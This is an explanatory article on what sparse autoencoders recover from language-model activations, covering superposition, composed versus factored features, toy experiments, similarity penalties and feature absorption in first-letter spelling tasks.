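# What sparse autoencoders recover when a model's features combine

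## What are sparse autoencoders, composed features and compositional encodings?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts people can interpret. SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. Researchers disagree about which parts an SAE finds. For example, a model might represent a red square by combining a feature for "red" with a feature for "square". An SAE trained on that model could recover those two features, or it could learn a single unit for "red square" that the model never uses. The single unit would fit the model's activity well but misdescribe how the model works.

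### Activations, features and superposition

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it holds a list of numbers for each token, called the activation, which later layers compute with. A single number in the list usually doesn't stand for just one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

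The usual explanation is that a feature, meaning a property the model itself represents or uses, corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and that this direction usually runs across many neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) calls a representation linear when its features are directions. If two features have directions $W_1$ and $W_2$ and are present with strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$, the activation is $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2$. The features themselves can be complicated functions of the text, because only the way they combine has to be linear. The best-known example of a linear representation comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king", minus the vector for "man", plus the vector for "woman", is close to the vector for "queen".

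A space with $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ directions at right angles to one another, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. In superposition, a model uses such directions to store more features than it has dimensions. This causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, others look slightly active too. Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks use superposition when features are rare. They trained a network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all five were constantly present, the network stored only the two most important, at right angles. When the features became sparse, it stored extra ones despite the interference. In a version with twenty features and five dimensions, the extra features first appeared as pairs pointing in exactly opposite directions. Superposition depended on a ReLU at the output, which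 replaces negative numbers with zero and so filters out small amounts of noise. A purely linear network never stored more than the top few features.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is an attempt to undo superposition. It takes an activation $x$, computes a strength for each of a large number of hidden units, and rebuilds $x$ from the few that are active. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, the two steps are

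$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x-b_d)+b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x}=b_d+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i .$$

The hidden units are the SAE's latents. The encoder, with weights $W_e$, gives latent $i$ a strength $f_i(x)$, and the decoder adds the latent's direction $d_i$, scaled by $f_i(x)$, to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The full set of directions is the dictionary. The SAE learns the weights, the directions and the constant biases $b_d$ and $b_e$ during training. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons.

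When a dictionary has more directions than the activation has dimensions, there are infinitely many ways to write $x$ as a sum of them. The SAE gets a usable answer only because its training loss favours sums with few terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x).$$

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The sum on the right is the L1 of the latents, their total strength, and $\lambda$ sets how much error training accepts in exchange for a lower total. Researchers mostly care about L0, the number of active latents, but L0 changes in jumps and gives gradient-based training no slope to follow, so the loss uses L1 instead. Doubling the length of every direction and halving every strength would halve the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction. Leask and colleagues (2025) note in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*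 that Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing the length of every direction at 1.

Neither term depends on what later layers do with $x$. Bricken and colleagues considered this an advantage because they could then use the latents' downstream effects as a separate check. They declined to say whether models are really made of such features or the features are a convenient description after the fact.

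Suppose a model represents coloured shapes with two numbers, one for colour and one for shape. Red contributes $(1,0)$, blue $(-1,0)$, square $(0,1)$ and circle $(0,-1)$, so a red square is $(1,1)$. Suppose also that an SAE has four latents, one pointing in each of these directions, with encoder weights equal to the directions and biases of zero. Red and blue need separate latents because a ReLU never returns a negative number, and the same is true of square and circle. The encoder takes the dot product of $(1,1)$ with each direction and gets 1 for red, −1 for blue, 1 for square and −1 for circle. The ReLU turns the negatives into zeros, and the decoder adds $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ to return exactly $(1,1)$. L0 and L1 are both 2.

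With $\lambda = 0.2$ the loss here is 0.40, all of it from the penalty. If both strengths drop to 0.9, the reconstruction becomes $(0.9, 0.9)$, which adds an error of 0.02 but lowers the penalty to 0.36, so the loss falls to 0.38. An L1 penalty therefore pulls strengths below their correct values, a bias that researchers call shrinkage.

Later designs deal with shrinkage by changing the function after the encoder. Suppose interference gives some unrelated latent a value of 0.1. A plain ReLU lets it through. A bias of −0.1 would silence it, at the price of taking 0.1 off every genuine strength. JumpReLU uses a threshold $\tau$ instead:

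$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\tau(z)=\begin{cases} z & \text{if } z>\tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With $\tau=0.5$, the stray 0.1 becomes 0 and a genuine 1 stays at 1. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) describes this as separating whether a latent is active from how strong it is. Training can then penalize L0 directly, using an approximate gradient to handle the jumps. TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty, and the loss in *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) is just the reconstruction error. This fixes the number of active latents in advance, however simple or complicated the input is. JumpReLU lets the number vary from input to input, but Leask and colleagues note that reaching a chosen average takes compute-intensive trial and error.

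These designs change how an SAE enforces sparsity, but they still push it to use few active latents. *AbsTopK* (2025) proves that the ReLU activation function corresponds to an L1 penalty, and that the JumpReLU and TopK activation functions correspond to L0 penalties.

### Two codes for a red square

Besides the four latents above, another dictionary also fits the coloured shapes. It has one latent per object: red square along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, red circle along $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, blue square along $(-1,1)/\sqrt2$ and blue circle along $(-1,-1)/\sqrt2$. For the activation $(1,1)$, the encoder computes about 1.41 for red square, 0 for red circle and blue square, and −1.41 for blue circle. Only the red square latent is active after the ReLU, and the decoder again returns $(1,1)$ exactly.

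| Object | Activation | Factored code: active latents | Composed code: active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | (1, 1) | red 1, square 1 | red square 1.41 |
| Red circle | (1, −1) | red 1, circle 1 | red circle 1.41 |
| Blue square | (−1, 1) | blue 1, square 1 | blue square 1.41 |
| Blue circle | (−1, −1) | blue 1, circle 1 | blue circle 1.41 |

Both dictionaries have four latents and reconstruct every object without error, so their losses differ only in the sparsity penalty. The factored code has an L0 of 2 and an L1 of 2, while the composed code has an L0 of 1 and an L1 of 1.41. With $\lambda=0.2$, the losses are 0.40 and 0.28, so training should learn the composed code. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) lists this tendency as a known limitation of SAEs and gives "red triangle" as an example.

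The features the model uses do not depend on which dictionary the SAE learned. If later layers read the colour number and the shape number independently, the model has factored features, one for each part. If some later layer instead responds to red squares as a unit, the model has a composed feature, and a "red square" latent is correct. The two-by-two case is unusual in having as many combinations as parts. Ten colours and ten shapes would need 20 factored directions or 100 composed ones.

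### Local codes, compositional codes and superposition

Either choice could have advantages for a model. Chris Olah (2023) worked through them in an informal note, *Distributed Representations*, using examples that the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe published in 1989. Thorpe asked how a set of on-off neurons might represent shapes of different colours.

In a local code, each neuron stands for one combination, such as "red square". Such a code can represent any set of objects at once, which a code built from parts cannot, though it seems wasteful. When a red circle and a blue square appear together, only the neurons for those two combinations switch on. In a code with separate neurons for red, blue, square and circle, all four switch on, just as they would for a red square and a blue circle.

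A local code also lets a later neuron pick out any selection of objects by a weighted sum. Suppose the later neuron should fire for red squares and blue circles only. From a local code it needs a positive weight on each of those two neurons. From separate colour and shape neurons, with weights $w$ and a firing threshold $t$, it would need

$$w_{red}+w_{square}>t,\quad w_{blue}+w_{circle}>t,\quad w_{red}+w_{circle}\le t,\quad w_{blue}+w_{square}\le t.$$

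Adding the left pair of conditions shows that the four weights sum to more than $2t$, but adding the right pair shows that they sum to at most $2t$, so no weights satisfy all four conditions.

Olah uses the local code to caution researchers who look for features with linear probes, which are simple classifiers fit to activations. A probe for "red" would work perfectly on a local code because it could add up the neurons for all the red objects, even though the code has no "red" feature. Reading a property out of a model's activations is therefore weak evidence that the model represents it separately.

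A compositional code has a neuron, or more generally a direction, for each colour and each shape, and represents an object by activating one of each. Thorpe called this "semi-local". A compositional encoding is any scheme in which a model represents a combination through reusable representations of its parts. The simplest is adding directions, but Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) collect many others in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* and warn that some could mislead methods that search for features.

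The main advantage of a compositional code is that it generalises. For example, a later neuron might have to learn to fire for red things from training data that contains red circles, blue circles and blue squares but no red squares. In a compositional code, training on red circles gives the neuron a positive weight on the red direction, and that weight also applies to red squares. In a local code, the red-square neuron was never on during training, so its outgoing weight never got a useful signal, and what the later neuron learned about red circles doesn't transfer to red squares. The advantage grows with the number of parts, because training data can cover ten colours and ten shapes far more easily than all hundred pairings.

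There is some evidence that trained networks end up with codes of this kind. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) gives the example of an image model whose representations of an elephant and of a pink ball, added together, come close to its representation of a picture containing both. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) set out requirements for handling unseen combinations of concepts. They proved that, under standard training, a model that meets these requirements must have representations that are sums of one component per concept, with different concepts at right angles. In three families of image models (CLIP, SigLIP and DINO) they found this structure only in part, and the models that had more of it did better on unseen combinations. These results make factored features a reasonable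 default guess for a model that generalises well. They don't establish that any particular layer of a language model has factored features, and since the structure was only partial, composed features could also be present.

Superposition differs from composition, though people call both "distributed representation". Thorpe's densest code represents every coloured shape with only four neurons, just as four bits represent sixteen numbers, by giving each object an arbitrary pattern. Each pattern stands for a whole combination, as in the local code, and no weighted sum of the neurons' activities can recover most of the individual colours and shapes.

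Olah argues that there is a tradeoff between the two strategies because both use the same space of activation patterns. With $m$ on-off neurons there are $2^m$ patterns. If $n$ features can occur in any mixture, the code needs $2^n$ patterns, so $n$ can be no larger than $m$. If the features never occur together, each needs only one pattern, so the code can hold up to $2^m$ of them, although recovering them takes a nonlinear step. Real features usually fall between these extremes. An object is rarely both red and blue, so the patterns that would mean "red and blue" are free for other uses. The two-number model above uses this to fit four features into two dimensions, with red and blue pointing in opposite directions, and square and circle likewise. Its code is both compositional and in superposition, so an SAE has to separate the superposed features without merging a color and a shape into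 one feature.

### The January 2025 exchange

Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025) used the colour and shape example to criticise the whole approach in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a January post written at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. They argued that methods which decompose one layer's activations in isolation will tend to find features of the activations, meaning the statistical structure of the data at that layer, whereas researchers want features of the model, meaning the ones its computation uses.

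A commenter on Chughtai and Bushnaq's post, probably Matthew Clarke, accepted its larger point but called its framing of composed features "slightly too strong". The commenter argued that in some cases, such as when features form a hierarchy, SAEs "might be able to pull out groups of latents that act compositionally", so "SAEs may be doing something more complex/weirder than only finding composed features". The comment links to two studies as evidence, one of which Clarke had published. The commenter also cautioned that the "relationship to any underlying model compositional encoding is unclear" and that the method "generally does not seem like a scalable approach".

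These three claims need different evidence. The claim that SAEs do something more complex than find composed features has a weak reading and a strong one. The weak reading is that some latents represent parts, which Chughtai and Bushnaq immediately granted in their reply. The strong reading is that several latents together represent a combination that none of them represents alone. In *Compositionality and Ambiguity* (December 2024), Clarke reported clusters of latents that fire together and seem to work this way in two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. Supporting the strong reading requires showing that the group holds information that someone reading the latents one at a time would miss.

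Even if such groups turned up everywhere, their link to the model's own encoding would still be unclear. A pattern among latents is a pattern in one layer's activations, and the probe for "red" shows that a property can easily be readable there without being a feature of the model. Settling the question requires looking at what later layers do. It was still unresolved in October 2026, when *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) pointed out that although an SAE's decoder adds latents together, their effects on the model's behaviour need not add, because later computation can make them reinforce or suppress one another.

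It is unclear from the comment what would fail to scale. The problem may be labour, because the number of possible groups grows much faster than the number of latents, and someone has to find and interpret the groups that matter. Or the effect itself may fade. Clarke found that clusters became smaller and rarer as the SAEs got wider, and suggested that they occur mainly in small dictionaries with coarse latents. If so, a better search procedure would reduce the labour but would find fewer and smaller clusters in the large dictionaries that researchers would most like to use.

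## When does sparsity favour combinations over their parts?

The argument that sparsity leads SAEs to learn combinations predates Chughtai and Bushnaq's post by almost a year. Till pointed out in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* (February 2024) that the L1 penalty is lower when one latent covers two features that often fire together. In the red square example, this cut the L1 penalty from 2 to about 1.41.

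This saving requires a latent for each combination, and that latent can't represent something else. Whether sparsity favours combinations depends on how many latents the SAE has, how much the features' strengths vary, how often the features appear separately, and how many are active at once.

### What a combined latent costs

Till imagined a model with three features and an SAE with three latents. Features 1 and 2 are common and often occur together, while feature 3 is rare. The SAE could learn one latent per feature, or it could learn feature 1, feature 2 and their combination, and leave out feature 3. In the second case, a researcher would see one latent that looks interpretable but isn't a feature of the model, and would have no sign that feature 3 exists.

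Suppose the three features are at right angles and each has strength 1 when present. With $\lambda=0.2$, and ignoring shrinkage, the combined latent lowers the loss by $0.2\times(2-1.41)\approx0.12$ whenever features 1 and 2 occur together. Leaving out feature 3 adds an error of 1 whenever it occurs but removes a penalty of 0.2, a net increase of 0.8. The combination therefore gives a lower average loss if features 1 and 2 occur together more than about seven times as often as feature 3 occurs. The threshold ratio falls to about 1.7 at $\lambda=0.5$ and rises to about 169 at $\lambda=0.01$.

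A low $\lambda$ therefore protects rare features, but Till doubted that a value low enough to do this would still be high enough to keep the latents interpretable. A wider SAE would have room for feature 3, but it might instead use the extra latents for more combinations, such as features 1 and 2 in different proportions.

The encoder also has to switch the combined latent on at the right times. One commenter asked Till which biases would do this, since an input with only feature 1 also has a component along the combined direction. Another commenter supplied an encoder that works if each feature is either absent or present at full strength. Write $a$ and $b$ for the strengths of features 1 and 2. With decoder directions of length 1, the three latents are

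$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b),\qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a),\qquad \sqrt2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1).$$

When only feature 1 is present, the first latent has strength 1 and the others are inactive. When both features are present, only the third latent is active, with strength 1.41. But if both features have strength 0.5, all three latents are inactive and the SAE misses the input completely.

To handle varying strengths, the combined latent would have to equal $\sqrt2$ times the smaller of $a$ and $b$, with a single-feature latent covering the difference. This would give a lower L1 penalty than separate latents at any strengths. However, an SAE's encoder computes each latent as the ReLU of a weighted sum, which can't give the smaller of two numbers because it is convex and the minimum is concave. In this set-up, the encoder can therefore achieve the full reduction in L1 only if the strengths are close to fixed.

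Till thought that combinations explained a finding by Bricken and colleagues. Their SAE with 512 latents had a latent for the word "the" in mathematical prose. Their SAE with 16,384 latents had one for "the" in complex analysis and another for "the" in topology and abstract algebra. Bricken and colleagues suggested that wider dictionaries were getting closer to the model's own fine-grained features. On Till's account, the model's features are things like "the", "mathematical prose" and "topology", and a wider SAE just has room for more of their combinations. If the combinations cover every context, the SAE doesn't need a latent for "the" alone. Both accounts fit the observation. Till proposed checking whether the direction for "the" in mathematical prose is roughly the sum of a direction for "the" and a direction for mathematical prose.

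### A toy model with known features

*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo et al., March 2024) tested the argument on a small network whose features the researchers had chosen. Each input had two sets of two features, like colour and shape, and exactly one feature in each set was active, with a strength between 0 and 1. The network compressed the four numbers into two and then recovered them. It stored each set as a pair of opposite directions, with the two sets at right angles, as in the coloured-shape example. Anders and colleagues then trained SAEs on the two hidden numbers.

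In the first dataset, the two active features always had the same strength. Five SAEs trained with identical settings all learned combinations, and only one learned any of the parts. In the second dataset, the two strengths were independent, and the SAEs learned the combinations even more cleanly. At high learning rates and low $\lambda$, some runs found parts, but other runs with the same settings reached a lower loss with combinations.

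Commenters questioned whether this was a failure. One pointed out that an SAE receives only the hidden activations, which don't show which features the researchers had in mind. Another noted that every activation in the first dataset lies on one of two diagonals, so the combinations are the natural features of that data. Anders agreed that on this dataset the SAE "isn't really learning 'composed features'" and wished the post had skipped to the second dataset. Anders still thought that learning a different set of directions would be a problem in language models, where it might be much harder to recover the original features.

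The second commenter made a similar objection to the second dataset, on the grounds that the diagonals are its principal components, meaning the directions in which the data varies most. That isn't quite right, since in both datasets the variance is the same in every direction. The diagonals do lower the L1, though. If the strengths are $a$ and $b$, latents for the parts have a total strength of $a+b$. Latents along the diagonals rebuild the same activation with a total of $\sqrt2$ times the larger of $a$ and $b$. Neither the post nor the comments work out the averages, but they are easy to calculate if the network stores each strength accurately:

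| Inputs | Average L1, parts | Average L1, combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Always a pair, equal strengths | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Always a pair, independent strengths | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 75% a single feature, 25% a pair with independent strengths | 0.63 | 0.77 |

So an SAE that minimises its loss should learn combinations on the first two datasets, although the margin on the second is small. (This makes it odd that the combinations came out more cleanly there, which also surprised Anders and colleagues.)

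The last row of the table describes a third dataset, in which 75% of inputs contained a single feature. The objection about natural features is much weaker here, because the parts regularly appear alone. The SAEs found the parts more often than before but still not reliably, and no choice of learning rate or $\lambda$ consistently helped. The L1 penalty, which Anders and colleagues blamed, favours the parts on this dataset. By the same calculation, the parts have the lower L1 whenever more than about 22% of inputs contain a single feature. Till's explanation in the comments is probably better. Till noticed that many of the SAEs had not minimised even their own loss, and suspected that networks this small get stuck. Anders replied that larger dictionaries seemed to get stuck less in preliminary runs.

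*A is for Absorption* (2024) describes a toy experiment in which an SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty perfectly recovered four individual features rather than combinations of them. The features were at right angles in a 50-dimensional space, each with a fixed strength of 1. One was present in 25% of inputs and the others in 5% each, independently of one another. Any given pair occurred together in at most 1.25% of inputs, and the L1 coefficient was only 0.00003, so a latent for a combination would have barely reduced the L1 term in the loss.

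Anders and colleagues acknowledged that two sets of two features are also a special case. Suppose instead that there are ten colours and ten shapes, all at right angles to each other, and each object has one of each at full strength. Each part occurs in 10% of inputs and each combination in 1%. With 20 latents, an SAE can give every part its own latent and reconstruct all 100 objects. If it used the 20 latents for combinations, it would represent 20 objects with a lower sparsity penalty but the other 80 badly. Widening the SAE to 100 latents makes the problem worse in this example, because every combination can then have its own latent, and combinations again incur a lower sparsity penalty than parts.

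### Penalising similar directions

Till proposed adding a loss term that penalises latents with similar directions, measured by cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles). Two combinations that share a part, such as "the in mathematics" and "the in physics", would point in similar directions, while their parts might not.

Anders and colleagues tried two penalties on the similarity between latents in their toy model, and neither worked. Penalising the average cosine similarity changed nothing, because the four combinations are the four parts rotated by 45 degrees, with the same angles between them. Penalising the average absolute similarity gave either the same solution or a worse one, in which two latents ended up pointing the same way. To separate, one of the two would have to rotate past a point where it is at 45 or 135 degrees to all three other latents.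 Its absolute similarities to them add up to 2.12 at that point, compared with 1 at the start, so the penalty keeps the two latents together.

The failure comes from the toy model's two-by-two geometry. "Square" is the exact opposite of "circle", which cancels the similarity that "red square" and "red circle" get from sharing "red". If all the parts were at right angles, the two combinations would have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and a penalty could distinguish combinations from parts.

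Results from language models are more encouraging. An early commenter on Till's post trained an SAE with 8,192 latents on a one-layer model. Adding a similarity penalty lowered the reconstruction score only from 0.846 to 0.828, with about 18 active latents rather than 17. *OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) then tested the idea at a larger scale, with 65,536 latents on the model Gemma 2 2B. Comparing every pair of latents would have been too slow, so at each training step they split the latents into random blocks of 8,192 and penalised each latent's similarity to its nearest neighbour in the block. In the main experiment, at layer 12, this reduced composition by 15%. At layer 20, the composition score fell from 0.49 to 0.34, while the share of variance explained fell only from 0.843 to 0.836.

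Till had predicted that reconstruction would get substantially worse if the model's features were not close to orthogonal, so the small loss of accuracy is some evidence that they are. Korznikov and colleagues compute the composition score by training a second SAE on the first one's directions and measuring how well it can rebuild them from a few shared components. This score is weaker evidence, because pushing directions apart will tend to lower it whether or not the new directions are the parts the model uses.

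Newer training methods raise the same difficulty. *C²R* (2026) reports less composition than competing methods on Gemma 2 2B and two 8-billion-parameter models, but it defines composition as the average similarity between each latent and its nearest neighbour. *MetaSAEs* (2026) trains with a penalty similar to the composition score, which applies to latents that a second SAE can rebuild from a few components. This is at least more selective than measuring similarity, since a latent can resemble one neighbour without being a combination.

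### Several active features per set

In all the examples so far, at most one colour and one shape are active at a time. Chughtai and Bushnaq used a different case in January 2025 to explain why they did not think SAEs only find composed features. They imagined two sets of nine features, with an average of three active in each set. A factored dictionary has 18 latents, of which 3 + 3 = 6 are active. A composed dictionary needs a latent for each of the 81 pairs. Each of the three active features in one set pairs with each of the three in the other, so 3 × 3 = 9 latents are active. The factored code is sparser, and they concluded that "a well-tuned SAE" would learn it. (They added that the sparser code need not be the one the model uses.)

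More generally, with $m$ sets and $k$ active features in each, the factored code has an L0 of $mk$ and the composed code has an L0 of $k^m$. The factored code is sparser when

$$k^m>mk,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad k>m^{1/(m-1)}.$$

The crossing point is exactly 2 for two sets and about 1.73 for three, and it falls towards 1 as the number of sets grows.

| Active features per set | Two sets: factored / composed L0 | Three sets | Four sets |
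|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 / 1 | 3 / 1 | 4 / 1 |
| 2 | 4 / 4 | 6 / 8 | 8 / 16 |
| 3 | 6 / 9 | 9 / 27 | 12 / 81 |

The red square is unusual in having only one active feature in each set. Combinations are sparser than their parts in that case, but when each set has two or more active features, they tie at best. A token in real text plausibly has several properties of the same kind at once, such as a few topics, so the counterexample seems likely to apply widely.

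### Three pairs instead of nine

The exchange ended there, and nobody in it checked whether the composed code really needs all nine pairs. It doesn't. Suppose features $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ are active in one set and $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_3$ in the other, all with strength 1 and all at right angles. The activation is then

$$x=(a_1+b_1)+(a_2+b_2)+(a_3+b_3).$$

Each bracket is one pair direction with length $\sqrt2$, so three pair latents, each at strength 1.41, rebuild the activation exactly. Their L0 is 3 and their L1 is about 4.24. The factored code's L0 and L1 are both 6, so the composed code is now better on both measures.

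The L1 doesn't depend on which pairs are active. Each pair direction adds the same amount to both sets, so if the strengths in each set add up to 3, the strengths of the pair latents must add up to $3\sqrt2\approx4.24$, even with all nine pairs active at about 0.47 each. An L1 penalty would therefore favour the composed code here, even with the L0 of 9 that Chughtai and Bushnaq counted.

The L0 is more sensitive to the strengths. Three pairs are enough only if each strength in one set matches a strength in the other. If the strengths are 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 in one set and 1.3, 0.9 and 0.8 in the other, both sets still add up to 3, but it takes at least five pairs to rebuild the activation. If the totals differ, pair latents alone can't rebuild it. The SAE then also needs latents for single features, and it typically uses six latents in total, the same number as the factored code.

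An SAE might also fail to find the three-pair solution. There are six ways to match three features with three others, and all of them produce the same activation. Suppose the encoder adds up the strengths of the two features in each pair and applies a threshold. Of the 81 pairs, the 9 with both features active get a value of 2, the 36 with one active feature get 1, and the other 36 get 0. A threshold can separate the 9 from the rest, but it can't pick three of them, because they all have the same value. An encoder that chose one pair, subtracted its contribution and then chose the next would find a three-pair solution, but a standard SAE doesn't choose pairs one at a time.

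Even when all nine pairs are on, a simple threshold gives the right strengths only in special cases. Each pair latent should have a strength of 0.47 when three features are active in each set and 0.71 when two are, but the encoder above gives it the same strength in both cases. Chughtai and Bushnaq specified three active features only as an average, so the number varies in their example, and this variation makes the composed code less accurate.

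The counterexample therefore requires an SAE that limits L0 rather than L1, and either an encoder that turns on every active pair or strengths that vary enough for the totals in the two sets to differ. With a ReLU SAE and an L1 penalty, the factored code might still be favoured because a one-pass encoder can't compute the composed code accurately, but comparing nine active pairs with six active factors doesn't establish that. The argument works better for a TopK SAE with $k=6$, which can represent the factored code exactly but can't activate nine pairs at once.

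### What freely varying strengths change

If the six strengths vary independently, no dictionary can get L0 below 6, however many combinations it contains. Any five latents can only rebuild activations in a five-dimensional slice. A finite dictionary has finitely many such slices, and together they can't fill the six dimensions in which the activations now vary. The five-pair solution worked only because equal totals had removed one dimension.

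*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) proves a more general result. It assumes that each activation is a sum of at most $K$ features, that every choice of $K$ features occurs, and that the features' strengths don't always obey a fixed linear rule, such as equal totals. It also assumes that the strengths can be recovered from the activation, which rules out dictionaries with opposite directions like the one in the toy model. Under these assumptions, no other dictionary that rebuilds every activation exactly can have a maximum L0 below $K$. Any such dictionary with fewer latents than features must use at least $2K$ latents for some activations.

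They illustrate this with a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". That one word is enough until the person has to describe a tree on its own, which takes "sidewalktree" and a second word meaning "no sidewalk". The vocabulary is then as large as it would be with "tree" and "sidewalk", but describing a lone tree takes two words instead of one. The same effect appears in the third toy dataset, where single-feature inputs made it sparser to represent the parts separately.

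A second theorem covers SAEs with fewer latents than the model has features, which is probably the usual case. If the SAE may use $K$ latents per input and its reconstruction is close enough to the best possible, it approximately recovers the most common features as separate latents. The theorem requires that, for any two features, each often occurs without the other, and that feature strengths spread over their whole range. It guarantees recovery only for features that are common compared with all those that don't fit in the dictionary, although simulations by Peng and colleagues recovered many more.

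This predicts that small and large SAEs should share many latents, whereas Till's account predicts that wider SAEs should tend to replace broad latents with narrower combinations. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a close match in every larger SAE. This result is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of Till's account, in which nearly every latent is a combination that splits further as the SAE grows. A milder version could still be true, since a very common combination could also persist across sizes.

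The theorems are also about the best possible dictionary under a limit on L0, with no restriction on the encoder. They do not cover an L1 penalty, which can favour combinations even when strengths vary independently, as in the second toy dataset.

Peng and colleagues expect an SAE to learn combinations when it has too few latents or too low a limit on L0. In an SAE with 4,096 latents, one latent responded to the word "transform", the Transformers franchise and electrical transformers, among other things. In an SAE with 131,072 latents, these had separate latents. A low limit on L0 can cause merging even in a wide dictionary. If an activation contains six equal features, an SAE limited to three active latents could reconstruct it exactly with latents for pairs of features, but would need a limit of six to do so with one latent per feature. Researchers know the right number in a toy model,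 but nobody knows it for a language model, where it presumably varies from token to token.

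## What do latents represent when features are nested or correlated?

In most of the examples so far, the parts could vary freely, so a red thing could be a square or a circle. But many real properties are nested. Every dog is an animal, so a model with a feature for each would never have "dog" active without "animal". Peng and colleagues' result about recovering common features does not cover this case, because it assumes that for any two features, each often occurs without the other. When features are nested, an SAE can learn a latent that represents neither a single part nor a combination of parts.

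### How a "dog" latent absorbs "animal"

Suppose "animal" (the parent feature) has direction $a$ and "dog" (the child feature) has direction $d$. Both directions have length 1, they are at right angles, and each feature has strength 1 when present. The activation is then $a$ for a cat and $a+d$ for a dog. An SAE could learn one latent for each feature, or it could learn this pair:

| Latent | Encoder weights | Decoder direction | Fires on |
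|---|---|---|---|
| "Animal" | $a-d$ | $a$ | Animals other than dogs |
| "Dog" | $d$ | $a+d$ | Dogs |

For a cat, the "animal" latent has strength 1 and the "dog" latent has strength 0, so the decoder returns $a$. For a dog, the two terms in the "animal" latent's encoder cancel, so its strength is 0. The "dog" latent has strength 1, and the decoder returns $a+d$. Both reconstructions are exact, and a dog needs only one active latent instead of two. This is called absorption because the specific latent's decoder direction now includes the general latent's direction, and the general latent is inactive when the specific one is active.

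*A is for Absorption* proves that an SAE can move gradually from the separate latents to the absorbed pair without any reconstruction error on the way. Let the "animal" encoder be $a-\delta d$ and the "dog" decoder be $d+\delta a$, with $\delta$ between 0 and 1. If a share $p_d$ of inputs contain dogs and a share $p_o$ contain other animals, the average total strength is

$$p_d(2-\delta)+p_o .$$

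Every increase in $\delta$ lowers the sparsity cost, so training pushes $\delta$ towards 1. If 5% of inputs contain dogs and 20% contain other animals, the average cost falls from 0.30 to 0.25.

The proof slightly overstates the saving because it lets the "dog" direction grow to length 1.41. If every direction has length 1, the total for a dog falls from 2 to 1.41, the same saving as for a red square. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proved that the L1 still falls under this constraint. It also showed that TopK creates the same incentive, since absorption frees one of the $k$ active latents to represent something else.

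A "red square" latent takes up an extra place in the dictionary, but absorption doesn't. Two latents still cover both "animal" and "dog", because "dog" never appears without "animal". So a shortage of latents, which was the main protection against combinations in the previous section, doesn't help here.

SAEs learn this pair in practice. In the four-feature toy experiment from the previous section, when one feature could occur only alongside another, the SAE learned the absorbed pair for those two and recovered only the unrelated features cleanly.

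When feature strengths vary, absorption is only partial. In one experiment in *A is for Absorption*, the parent feature's strength varied around 1. When both features were at 1.00, the child latent had a strength of 1.27 and the parent latent 0.22. When the parent feature dropped to 0.90, the parent latent fell to 0.12, and at 0.75 it did not activate. If the child latent's direction has length 1, a strength of 1.27 supplies 1.00 of the child feature and about 0.78 of the parent feature. The parent latent supplies the rest, so the parent feature's strength is the sum of the two latents' contributions to it.

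The parent latent can also weaken without strict nesting. When the child feature occurred without its parent 5% of the time, the parent latent had a strength of 0.67 rather than 1.00 on inputs with both features.

### First letters in a language model

The first evidence of absorption in language models came from a spelling task. *A is for Absorption* used prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T" with Gemma 2 2B, because the correct answer is known for every token. The researchers trained a linear probe for each letter and compared it with the best-matching latent in SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection. These SAEs had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, and none performed as well as the probes.

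One latent at layer 3 looked like a detector for words that start with S. It fired on "snake", "soggy" and "steam" but not on "short", although the model can spell "short". Another latent fired on variants of "short" instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, compared with 0.52 for the main latent. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main latent did.

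The researchers then checked whether the model used that contribution. Switching off the "short" latent lowered the model's preference for the correct letter far more than switching off any other latent. After they removed the part of its direction that lay along the probe, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. This is better evidence than a probe alone because it shows that later layers depend on the absorbed component. It doesn't show that the model stores "starts with S" separately from the word "short".

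To measure how common absorption was, the researchers looked for tokens that the probe classified correctly but on which none of the main latents for the letter activated. They counted such a token as absorption if one other latent, at least slightly aligned with the probe, had by far the largest effect on the model's spelling. Average rates reached roughly a third of the tokens that the probe classified correctly. Wider and sparser SAEs had higher rates. The researchers also found absorption in L1 and TopK SAEs on smaller models from other families.

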